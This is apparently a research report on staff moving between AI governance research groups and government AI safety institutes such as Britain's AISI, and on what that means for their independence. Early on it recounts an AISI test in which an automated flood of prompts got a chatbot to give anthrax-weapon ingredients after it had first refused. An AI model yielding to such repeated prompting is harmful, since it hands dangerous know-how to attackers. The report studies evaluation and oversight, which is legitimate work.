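# Shared staff and advisers between AI governance research groups and government AI safety institutes, and the effect on independence

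## The institutes, the research groups and what independence means

Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, before she became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that she would become AISI's vice-chair and also take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

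AISI is one of several AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks, usually without power to regulate. Few people know how to do this work, and many of them have come from AI companies or from AI governance research groups, which are university centres and non-profits that study how AI should be governed. Some later go back. These people can bring useful research into government quickly, but they can also make an institute less independent, because they may share their former colleagues' assumptions or be thinking about their next job. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on AI evaluations directly, so arguments on either side rely on career records, traced examples and comparisons with other fields.

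### How an institute tests a model it cannot demand

Britain and the United States both announced their institutes in November 2023, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) grouped these three together in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. All were technical government bodies limited to the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. They did research, worked on standards and cooperated with other governments, but evaluations were central to their work. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can help someone mount a cyber-attack or whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them.

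*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes one such test, which the paper's reporters watched in May 2026. Four AISI experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. AISI passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

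AISI needs the developer's consent to test a model before its release. The same was true in the United States, where the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in August 2024. Such arrangements can work well. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside America to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and that it released its findings six days after the company announced the model. But AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models, and developers can withhold the models themselves. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cited a Financial Times report in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. A government spokesperson replied that the two still collaborated closely, which does not fully address the report. Access can also depend on the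 US government. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* describes a White House ban on British access to the newest American models, which ended after the British AI minister lobbied against it.

The British government chose not to give the institute legal power. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, stated that the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Araujo and colleagues saw practical advantages in this, because a body without regulatory duties avoids much of the procedure that comes with them and can stay small and quick. It also keeps out of some political fights. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, both runs evaluations and regulates the AI market. In Britain, a bad test result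 has no automatic consequence, though the developer may fix the model or a minister may decide to act.

### AISI and the US centre in late 2026

Both bodies have changed since 2023. The American one, which is part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By November 2026, the Associated Press was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Here, "the US centre" refers to the body under all three names.

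AISI has changed its name once, and the department that founded it no longer exists. Andy Burnham dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when he became prime minister in July 2026, as Verdict described in *The fall of DSIT*. Tech.eu, in *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026), gave AISI's new home as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, while Verdict and Raconteur, in *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, named the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office is more likely to be right, since it announced Leung's appointment and its spokesperson answered the press about AISI in September. However, when AISI's directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November 2026, the web page's footer still placed AISI in the abolished department.

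| | AISI | The US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Cabinet Office | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department |
| Budget | £66m a year, by the AI Security Institute's own account | $10m a year, according to the Associated Press |
| Staff | Roughly 100 in May 2026, according to The New York Times | Around a dozen in 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues |
| Leadership | Directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell; chair Ian Hogarth; vice-chair Jade Leung | No permanent director; the head of the parent institute is acting director |

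The staff figures are the least reliable entries. AISI claims more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, so the newspaper's total may be low. The US figure is two years old. The Associated Press still called the centre "tiny" in November 2026 and also reported departures. The budget figures are more reliable. £66m is about $88m at the exchange rate The New York Times used, which fits the Associated Press's estimate that the US centre gets one-eighth of AISI's funding.

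The degree of overlap depends on the size of the institute as well as the number of people shared. Two recruits from the same research group would make up a sixth of a staff of twelve, but only two per cent of a staff of a hundred.

### The research groups

Several organisations come up repeatedly. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of the University of Oxford and is now an independent non-profit that publishes policy research and runs fellowships for people entering the field. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is a centre within the university's Oxford Martin School, which in July 2024 published an early paper on what AI safety institutes should do. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, studies technology and national security and translates Chinese policy documents, including AI safety standards. RAND,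 which is far older and larger than these groups, has advised the American government since the 1940s and works on many subjects besides AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, advises the British government on extreme risks, including those from AI.

Unlike the other groups, METR, a non-profit in California, tests models itself, particularly how long a task they can complete on their own. It therefore does similar work to an institute but has the legal form of a research group. Like the institutes, it depends on AI companies for access. The Associated Press pointed out that these companies can limit what independent evaluation firms see or do without them altogether.

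### Forms of overlap

People can connect a research group to an institute in five ways. The simplest is a job move, where somebody leaves one employer for the other. They are no longer paid by the old employer, but they keep the friendships and way of thinking they had there, and they may move back. Repeated moves in both directions are called a revolving door. In a secondment, the home employer lends a person for a fixed period and continues to employ them, so their return is planned from the start. A double post means that somebody works for two organisations at once. Leung's vice-chair role and fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution are an example, although Hoover studies public policy generally and is not an AI governance group in the narrow sense. An advisory seat lets a person advise an organisation without joining its staff. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, sits on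 AISI's advisory board. In joint authorship, staff of both organisations write a paper together without changing jobs, and each side's ideas enter the other's work.

These ties all differ from a tie to a company. OpenAI and Google sell the products under test, and a bad result can cost them money or delay a launch. GovAI sells no models. A research group stands to gain influence, because a group whose proposals become government practice will find it easier to raise money and recruit. That gives it a smaller stake than a developer has in the result of any single test, and perhaps a larger stake in what the institute chooses to test.

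Selling an investment can remove a financial conflict of interest, but it can't change a person's convictions about which risks matter most. Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the institute.

The distinction is hard to apply because people often work on both sides of it. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the non-profit from which METR grew, and then joined the US centre in 2024. If an institute adopts a testing method that such a person has used in all three places, an outsider will struggle to tell whether it came from a company or a research group, or whether it was simply the best method available. A record that lists only someone's last employer will also omit their earlier ties.

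### Four kinds of independence

An evaluator is independent if it can choose, conduct and publish its work without pressure. That pressure can come from companies, ministers, funders or a single school of thought, and an institute may be well protected against one source but exposed to another.

The founders of AISI wanted "external evaluations independent of commercial pressures", because most testing took place inside AI companies and nobody outside could verify the results. Developers still have some influence over an institute, since they can refuse it access and offer its staff jobs. The New York Times reported that AISI pays at most £145,000 a year below its senior leaders, while many of its staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some called their time in government a "tour of duty", which implies that it will end, and a person who expects to return to industry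 has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Their decision to turn down higher pay is some evidence against this concern.

It is harder for a body inside a ministry to claim independence from ministers. In 2023 the government said AISI would probably test for biased outputs, among other things. In February 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work would not change. Both statements can be true only if AISI was doing little on bias by then. Openly changing an institute's remit differs from pressing it to change a result, and elected ministers have a fair claim to decide what a public body studies. Still, the episode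 shows that AISI does not set its own remit. The same worry has grown in the United States, where officials at the US centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

Taxpayers fund both institutes through the government, so any influence from private donors is indirect. Research groups often depend on philanthropic grants, and a donor who supports the groups that train an institute's future staff has some influence on the institute without giving it money. AISI also has more than £15m to give in grants to outside researchers, and a research group that hopes for one has a reason to soften its public criticism of AISI.

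An institute could be free of all these pressures and still be biased if its staff had learned from the same people which dangers deserve attention. Araujo and colleagues cite critics at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, who argued in 2024 that AISI-style evaluations can be gamed, cover bias and fairness poorly, and miss what happens when people use a model in real settings. This criticism is about which questions evaluators choose, and it could hold even if everyone involved is honest. Ties to research groups most directly threaten an institute's independence in making that choice. Agreement among experts doesn't prove bias, since they may agree because the evidence is good, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it comes from the evidence or from a shared background.

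### Whether testing without regulation prevents capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Araujo and colleagues took this risk seriously because institutes have to work closely with companies to get models before release, and officials who depend on those relationships may become lenient with the companies. They argued that institutes should be transparent, keep to technical work and leave regulation to other agencies. Their reasoning seems to be that a company has less to gain from winning over a body that can neither approve nor forbid its products, so the two can cooperate with less risk.

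They also gave the opposing case, that an agency with both the expertise and the power to regulate might write technically sounder rules, and that outside experts might find it easier to take part. They reported a worry that voluntary cooperation would make governments less willing to regulate.

The argument for separation looks weaker in late 2026 than it did in 2024. A company has little to gain from capturing an institute with no legal powers, but the institute depends on the company's goodwill for access, and the report about Anthropic's withheld model suggests the possible consequences. Separation also requires a regulator elsewhere in government to act on the institute's findings. In the United States, the Associated Press reported that the Trump administration has asked companies to police themselves and has not said how it will monitor them. In Britain, *The UK's AI Security Institute*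 (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

Araujo and colleagues published their study through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, itself an AI governance research group, and they discuss capture by industry but not by such groups. Leaving regulation to other bodies does not widen the group of people who design the tests. It may narrow that group, because an institute that stays small, expert and "mission-driven", as they recommend, will tend to recruit people who already share the mission.

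## Theories of how shared staff help or bias an evaluator

Hiring people who already share a mission might make an institute's tests better or worse. Economists who study public agencies have mostly looked at what officials stand to gain, especially from their next job. Lawyers and political scientists have paid more attention to what officials believe and whom they learned it from. Most of this work concerns regulators and companies, so it needs some adapting to apply to AI safety institutes and research groups.

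### Capture and the next job

George Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A rule that enriches one industry costs each voter little, so few voters learn about it, while the firms have a lot at stake and can offer politicians money and votes. In the early 1930s, for instance, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks that competed with the railways to 7,000 pounds of cargo, but let trucks that did not compete carry 14,000.

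An industry can use jobs to reward people in government who favor it. Stigler guessed that leading legislators took much of their reward outside politics. This would explain why so many were lawyers, because a company can send work to a congressman's law firm but would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor. ProMarket (2021), a website on economics and regulation, lists employment after politics among the rewards an industry can offer. According to the job-prospects version of capture theory, officials may also treat a possible future employer gently without anyone making a deal or mentioning a job.

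Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. His claim that regulation "as a rule" is acquired by the industry and run mainly for its benefit was probably too strong. A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman has restated the thesis in less absolute terms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

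Stigler's capture theory could also apply to research groups. He thought that an industry "or other group of like-minded people" could use the state for its own purposes, and he counted universities as an "education industry" with a "masterful skill" at obtaining public money. AI governance groups also want grants and influence. But the benefits that mattered most in his theory, such as barriers against new competitors and official price-fixing, require a state that can compel people. An AI safety institute can offer a research group little more than a grant or the prestige of having its testing method adopted. Capture theory therefore gives stronger grounds for worrying about a tester who wants to join OpenAI than about one who wants to return to GovAI, though the second might still hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed GovAI.

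### Rigour as a way to get hired

Wanting an outside job could also make an official stricter. Economists call the skills and knowledge that a person can sell to an employer "human capital". On the human-capital account, officials who want to be hired elsewhere have to show that they are good at their work, and an evaluator does this by finding faults that other people miss. A company that wants to secure its models has little use for a tester who was easy to satisfy. The prospect of a good job later may also attract able people to a public body that can't match company salaries.

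How the prospect of a later job affects an evaluator's work depends on what the future employer wants and can see. If an institute publishes detailed evaluations under its staff's names, employers can see how rigorous their work is. If it keeps most findings confidential, an employer may have to rely on personal acquaintance, which rewards being agreeable. An employer might also be hiring for contacts in government, in which case the quality of someone's tests hardly matters.

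The account seems right about some kinds of work that research groups do and doubtful about others. METR tests models itself, so it has a strong reason to hire careful testers. A group that mainly writes policy papers may care more about whether a candidate agrees with it on which risks are serious.

### Cultural capture

Both of these accounts assume that officials weigh up their own interests. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the American law professor James Kwak looked for influences that would work even on officials who didn't. He wanted to know why federal bank regulators had so often sided with the banks in the years before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. He thought it was hard to prove that they had knowingly acted against the public interest, since many people had sincerely believed the arguments for deregulation. He suggested that regulators are more likely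 to adopt a position if it comes from someone in their own group (identity), someone they look up to (status) or someone in their social network (relationships).

Experiments support the first two. People give more money to members of their own group even when experimenters assign people to groups at random. In one study of status, researchers gave players a trivia quiz and called some of them "stars," choosing them in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak also describes a visit to a large financial institution in 2010 by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency. A man who worked for the bank's regulator told an executive, "No, I'm one of you," after the executive mistook him for one of the visitors.

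Job moves strengthen these ties even when no one hopes for a reward. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak concluded that regulators and the industry's representatives were the same people at different points in their careers. That description fits AI safety institutes and research groups at least as well. An official who came from a research group may respect its senior researchers and still see them socially, and will probably be less wary of them than of a company's lobbyist.

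Kwak's example of the US Environmental Protection Agency is closer to AI safety than his banking examples. People who choose to work there probably already have strong views about protecting the environment. Those views help them resist polluting companies, although some critics say that environmental groups have captured the agency instead. An AI safety institute that recruits from research groups could likewise gain independence from companies but lose some independence from a school of thought. Kwak also cites the legal scholars Bagley and Revesz, who doubt that ideology matters so much. They argue that agency staff care more about their careers, the quality of their work and professional norms, which is close to the human-capital account.

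Cultural capture is a very hard theory to test. Somebody's belief always has several possible explanations, as Kwak admits, and in most cases nobody can prove that culture was the deciding one.

### Epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas described similar networks much more favourably. In a 1992 article in *International Organization*, he defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in their field. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and practical aims.

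Such a community gains influence when governments face a technical problem they don't understand. Officials ask its experts to explain the problem and advise on which responses make sense. Some of these experts then take government posts, where they can turn the advice into policy. If members do this in several countries at once, those countries' policies will tend to converge. In Haas's best-known case, pollution in the Mediterranean, marine scientists and ecologists gained influence inside national governments and persuaded them to support a joint clean-up plan.

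AI policy has the conditions that Haas described. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, who in technology are usually dominant companies with their own interests. Research groups can give governments another source of expertise. If nobody moved between these groups and the institutes, officials might depend even more on developers to explain how a model works.

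Haas and Kwak would both expect friendships between the research groups and the institutes, a common vocabulary, and ideas that arrive with new staff. They differ on why those ideas last. In Haas's account, members share standards of evidence and should give up a belief that fails them, whereas in Kwak's a belief can survive because of who holds it. The two accounts are therefore easiest to tell apart after a test has contradicted the shared view.

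### Which channels AI policy experts notice

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked AI policy experts how companies influence American policy. They held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former; five were with academics and other researchers; and ten were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

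Kevin Wei interviewed the experts, showing them a table of possible channels and asking which were most relevant and whether any were missing. Two colleagues then coded the transcripts independently. Each count below is the number of interviews in which experts called that channel important. The right-hand column, which extends the channels to research groups, is this report's addition.

| Channel | Interviews, of 17 | Could it apply to a research group? |
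|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Yes, by proposing which risks to test and how |
| Advocacy | 13 | Yes, through meetings, papers and consultations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Yes, with the group as the target of company money |
| Information management | 9 | Rarely, since most groups have few secrets |
| Status | 7 | Yes, where officials defer to well-known researchers |
| Media capture | 7 | A little |
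| Revolving door | 3 to 6 | Yes |
| Group identity | 3 to 6 | Yes |
| Relationship networks | 3 to 6 | Yes |
| Capture of private auditors and standards bodies | 3 to 6 | Yes, as the target or as a member |
| Public relations | 3 to 6 | A little |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A little, for example speaking invitations |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Hardly |
| Information overload | 1 | Hardly |
| Private threats | 0 | Hardly |

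Experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, and it is the channel that best fits research groups. A group that invents a way to measure a dangerous capability influences every institute that adopts the measure, whether or not any of its staff move. The revolving door came up much less often, and the experts disagreed about it. Some saw no major problem yet. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because so few credible experts both lacked ties to industry and would stay out of it after leaving government. Another expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules because of that person's connections, which supports the job-prospects account more than the human-capital one.

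The interviews provide less evidence about cultural capture by research groups than the table might suggest. Seven experts worried about status, but none thought regulators identified with the AI industry the way bank regulators had identified with banks. Nobody asked whether officials identified with think tanks. Most interviewees worked at think tanks, universities and similar bodies, so they may not have seen their own influence as worth reporting. The researchers were in a similar position, since Wei was a fellow at RAND and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the study.

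Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, so a research group can't capture anyone under their definition. They mention in passing that other interest groups can influence policy in different ways, and cite a 2023 paper, *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*. The public-interest part of their definition is worth keeping for research groups too, because influence that leaves the public better off isn't capture. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured by early 2024.

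More recent work also focuses on companies. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps industry interference and government complicity. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes former policymakers who went on to advise or work for major AI companies.

### When expertise is worth some bias

All four accounts leave a practical question open. Suppose that people from research groups really are more expert and also share a bias. Should an institute hire them? A standard formula from statistics helps here:

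mean squared error = bias² + variance

An expert might have to estimate how many percentage points a model would add to a beginner's chance of completing some dangerous task. If the expert made many such estimates, the mean squared error would be their average squared distance from the truth. Bias is how far too high or too low the estimates are on average, and variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely they scatter. The mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance because each miss is the sum of a constant part, the bias, and a random part that averages zero. When that sum is squared and averaged, the cross term disappears.

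In an example with invented numbers, an outsider has no bias but knows the subject less well than an insider, so the outsider's estimates of a danger have a standard deviation of 10 points. Their mean squared error, which is the bias squared plus the variance, is 0 + 100 = 100. An insider from a research group overestimates the danger by 5 points on average, but the insider's estimates are more consistent, with a standard deviation of 6 points, so their mean squared error is 25 + 36 = 61. An institute that can consult only one person should choose the insider in this example, despite the bias.

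The result changes when there are several judges. If their random errors are independent, averaging the estimates of *n* people divides the variance by *n*, because some guess too high where others guess too low. Averaging does not reduce a bias they all share. A panel of *n* outsiders therefore has an error of 100/*n*, while a panel of *n* insiders has an error of 25 + 36/*n*.

| Judges | Error of outsiders | Error of insiders |
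|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 61 |
| 2 | 50 | 43 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 37 |
| 9 | 11.1 | 29 |
| 100 | 1 | 25.4 |

With three or more judges, a panel of outsiders has less error than a panel of insiders. Adding insiders never brings their error below 25, because they share the same bias. That bias makes up less than half of a single insider's error but 25 of the 29 points for a panel of nine, so a shared outlook does more harm to a panel's judgment than to one expert's. The same problem affects the review of evaluations. A reviewer who learned the subject from the same people as the evaluation's writer may catch a slip in the arithmetic but will probably miss an assumption that both of them hold.

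Including some insiders can still reduce a panel's error. A panel of eight outsiders and one insider has an error of 10.6, slightly better than nine outsiders, because the insider's consistency reduces the error by more than one-ninth of the insider's bias adds to it. A panel of insiders from rival schools does better still. If five overestimate by 5 points and five underestimate by 5, their biases cancel and the error is only 3.6, compared with 10 for ten outsiders. So whether research groups disagree with one another may matter more than how many people an institute hires from them.

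The example generously assumes that outsiders have no bias and that their errors are independent. Both assumptions may be false for AI researchers outside the research groups. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes the AI research community as culturally rather homogeneous and closely tied to industry. It cites an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers in which performance values far outweighed user rights and ethical principles. If a shared outlook gave the outsiders' errors a correlation of just 0.2 with one another, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, nine outsiders would have an error of 28.9, almost the same as the insiders'.

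The size of the insiders' bias also matters. With a bias of 2 instead of 5, outsiders would need 17 judges to outperform insiders. With a bias above 8, even a single outsider would outperform a single insider. Nobody knows the figures for an AI safety institute, and an institute doesn't usually average separate estimates. Its staff talk to each other and a senior person decides, so one respected colleague's mistake can spread to everyone. The formula also applies only once somebody has chosen the question, so if every insider overlooks the same risk, there will be no estimates of it to average.

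### What each account predicts

Researchers have tested several of these ideas in other fields. For AI safety institutes, the accounts would lead an observer to expect the following.

- **Job prospects:** Staff who later join a company or research group treat it more gently than their colleagues do, especially shortly before they leave.
- **Human capital:** Staff who later get good outside jobs find more faults and run harder tests than those who stay, including tests of their future employers.
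- **Cultural capture:** Officials favour the ideas of former colleagues even when they have no plans to go back, and they keep favouring them after contrary results.
- **Epistemic communities:** Methods spread to several institutes as members of the network take posts there, and the institutes drop those methods if they fail by the network's own standards.
- **Shared bias:** When outsiders repeat an institute's evaluations, the differences mostly point in one direction, and adding reviewers from the same background does little to reduce them.

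## Public records of staff moving between research groups and institutes

Testing any of these predictions would first require knowing who has worked at both a research group and an institute, and in which order. The public evidence consists of staff biographies, annual reports and press announcements. These show that people move in both directions and that some leave and come back, but they are much less useful for estimating how many people do either.

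### Joining AISI from research groups, companies and universities

Jade Leung co-founded the research group GovAI and was its head of research and partnerships between 2017 and 2020, according to BusinessCloud, a British technology news site. She then spent just under three years at OpenAI, first as a governance and policy adviser and finally as governance lead. She joined AISI in October 2023 and was its chief technology officer by May 2024. In August 2025 the government also made her the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and she split her time between the two jobs (the next section covers her other simultaneous posts). She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026, for what the Cabinet Office called "personal circumstances", and became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce at the same time.

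A record of only each person's last employer would list Leung as a recruit from OpenAI and omit GovAI. That would be misleading because she helped found GovAI and kept in touch with it, although she left three years before joining AISI. In November 2025 she gave a talk at GovAI's London office.

Press reports also get dates wrong. Capacity's *Ex-OpenAI exec named UK Prime Minister’s new AI advisor* stated in August 2025 that Leung had been AISI's chief technology officer for nearly two years. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), she had worked there for that long but had held the title for at most eighteen months. This error, though minor in a news story, would matter in a study that tried to match people's jobs to the dates of particular evaluations.

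AISI's first research directors came from a company and a university. Geoffrey Irving had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, before he took the job in December 2023. UKTN (2024), a technology news site, reported that Chris Summerfield, a professor at Oxford, would join too, and by May 2024 Yarin Gal, also an Oxford academic, was a third director. Counting every Oxford academic as a recruit from a governance group would overstate the overlap. GovAI began at Oxford and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is still part of the university, but Summerfield is a neuroscientist and Gal works on machine learning.

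### GovAI's fellows, scholars and secondments

Most of the people who move are less prominent than Leung, and GovAI's annual reports contain the most useful figures about them. GovAI runs two main programmes. Its seasonal fellows spend three months on a supervised research project, attend seminars and meet people who work in the field. Its research scholars hold visiting positions for a year. The figures below come from GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026), except for the rate in the third row, which is calculated from the two rows above it.

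| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal fellows | 36 | 81 |
| Fellowship applications | 9,700 | 18,000 |
| Fellows per 1,000 applications | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Research scholars | 14 | 15 |
| Government bodies named as fellows' destinations | Britain's technology department, the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce | AISI |
| Government bodies named as scholars' destinations | The EU AI Office | AISI |
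| Bodies named as hosts of seconded staff | The technology department, AISI, the OECD | The technology department, the OECD |

The technology department is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed AISI in both years. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation that does economic research and compares its members' policies.

The report's main text gives 81 fellows for 2025, but the director's introduction gives 74. The figure of 81 matches the reported 125% increase from 36. The figure of 74 may leave out some kinds of participant, but the report doesn't explain the difference.

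GovAI also estimates that, one year on, about 60% of former fellows hold a longer-term job in AI governance. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including AI safety more broadly. This estimate doesn't show how many of the 81 fellows from 2025 went into government. Few of them had been gone for a year when the report came out, so the estimate must come mainly from earlier cohorts. AI governance jobs can also be at think tanks or companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, where some of the 2025 fellows went, and the report doesn't divide the 60% by type of employer.

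It is also hard to tell how much the fellowship helped people's careers. GovAI took about 24 fellows from 670 applications in 2023, and people who got through that selection may well have been able to get jobs at AISI anyway. In GovAI's 2024 alumni survey, the average respondent thought the programme had brought their career forward by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. But respondents were judging a programme that had chosen them, and the survey had no comparison group. Applicants who just missed a place would make a good one.

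The alumni also credited GovAI with expanding their professional networks, which they thought had helped their later careers a lot. GovAI decided to put more effort into building these networks, and held its first alumni reunion in 2025. The relationships can continue long after the fellowship, and they are useful to an official who needs to find an expert quickly. Kwak thought this kind of relationship could also make officials more receptive to an idea.

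A secondment is a closer tie than a former fellowship. GovAI reported for 2024 that some of its team had been seconded to DSIT and to AISI itself. For 2025 it named DSIT but not AISI. In both annual reports GovAI said that secondments had increased, but it gave no figures apart from two people at the OECD. It also didn't describe what the secondees did. Someone sent to DSIT might have worked on AISI's business or on an unrelated bill.

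GovAI probably lent AISI few people, since it had only about 30 full-time staff at the end of 2024 and 40 a year later. Even a few people can matter if they hold influential positions. Markus Anderljung, who now directs GovAI's policy and research, was once seconded to the Cabinet Office as a senior AI policy specialist, before AISI moved there. His career shows that a secondee can go on to decide what a research group studies.

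### Leaving AISI for research groups and non-profits

Antony Declercq was AISI's head of institutional strategy and led the British government's work on how to design institutions for AI security regulation. He now leads research on frontier AI policy at RAND Europe. His RAND biography describes work on how to turn early evidence and voluntary cooperation into enforceable safeguards, which is close to what he did in government. He is also a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute.

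Declercq's move fits the human-capital account reasonably well, since RAND gained somebody who had worked on the problem inside government. It also fits the job-prospects account, because an official who hoped to join RAND might have been kinder to its proposals, though we can't tell from his career record whether he was. Before AISI he had worked on digital regulation at another department, and earlier at international internet organisations, so he didn't bring a research group's outlook to AISI from a previous job.

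Peter Wallich was a senior AI risk adviser at AISI and is now a senior research programme manager at the Constellation Institute, an American AI safety non-profit. At AISI, he and a colleague developed training on advanced AI that reached more than 400 civil servants. At Constellation, he manages the relaunch of the Astra Fellowship, which trains AI safety researchers and, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, is meant to make them easier for employers to find. Some of its graduates could end up at AISI, so Wallich may be helping to prepare the institute's future staff.

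In the same interview, Wallich explained why the British government struggles to hire these people. Promotion structures are rigid, and long security checks can stop experts who are new to Britain from sharing what they know in classified settings. He also thought that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels could make unusual technical talent harder to spot. He may be right, but hiding names also makes it harder for recruiters to favour people they know. AISI has piloted a quicker hiring procedure that still requires interviews and oversight, which seems a sensible compromise provided the jobs are advertised widely enough to reach people outside the usual networks.

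Tom Reed worked at AISI, mostly on testing models before their release, then joined GovAI as a research scholar. He has since become a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. GovAI's annual report for 2025 mentions scholars who left for AISI and lists Reed among the new scholars, but it doesn't mention that he had come from AISI, so anyone relying on it would miss his move out of government.

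Irving has also left. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a non-profit to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The non-profit is now called Resolution, and other members of AISI's alignment team have joined him there. He called AISI his favourite job so far and the first organisation he had known that was "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously". He meant this as praise, and people who care about a risk probably do test for it more carefully, but one would also expect to hear this about an institute whose staff share an outlook.

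A strict definition of overlap would include only the departures of Declercq and Reed, because RAND and GovAI both study how AI should be governed. A broader definition would include all four departures, since Constellation and Resolution are non-profits concerned with AI safety, although Constellation mainly supports researchers and Resolution does technical work.

### De Zoete's return to government

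Henry de Zoete was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until July 2024. He led the British government's work on the Bletchley Park summit and on setting up AISI. He then became a senior adviser and visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In August 2026 he returned to government as director of AISI. UKTN reported the appointment in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*.

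This is the clearest example of a revolving door between AISI's part of government and a research group. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* lists an earlier spell as a special adviser at the Department for Education, four years on the Cabinet Office's board and a start-up that he founded and led until its sale. His career has been mostly in politics and business, with about two years at Oxford, so it would be misleading to describe him as an Oxford researcher who entered government. He may have picked up the initiative's ideas at Oxford, or the initiative may have wanted him because he already had ideas and contacts of his own.

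It is unclear whether he still holds the Oxford post. The school's profile describes the post in the present tense but doesn't mention his job at AISI, so the profile was probably written before he took that job. AIGI, the Oxford initiative, described him as its senior adviser and visiting fellow at an event in New Delhi, but that was before the India AI summit of February 2026. If he has kept the post, AISI's director also has a role at a group that publishes advice on what AI safety institutes should do. That would be a closer tie than if he had given up the post when he returned, and a stronger reason for disclosure.

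De Zoete's predecessor, Adam Beaumont, followed the same pattern with GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He was its chief AI officer before he became AISI's interim director in 2025, and he returned there when de Zoete took over. He might have been thinking about his next job at GCHQ just as much as another official might think about one at GovAI or OpenAI. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said his appointment would probably strengthen AISI's links with the intelligence agencies. The research groups were therefore competing with at least one other strong influence on what AISI should study.

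Nate Burnikell, who took over alongside de Zoete, was promoted from within the institute. UKTN reported that he would "join" AISI from DSIT, but his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, shows that he had worked at the institute and its predecessor since before the Bletchley summit, most recently as deputy director of its research unit. Someone who relied on the press report would wrongly count him as a new arrival.

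### The US centre and other institutes

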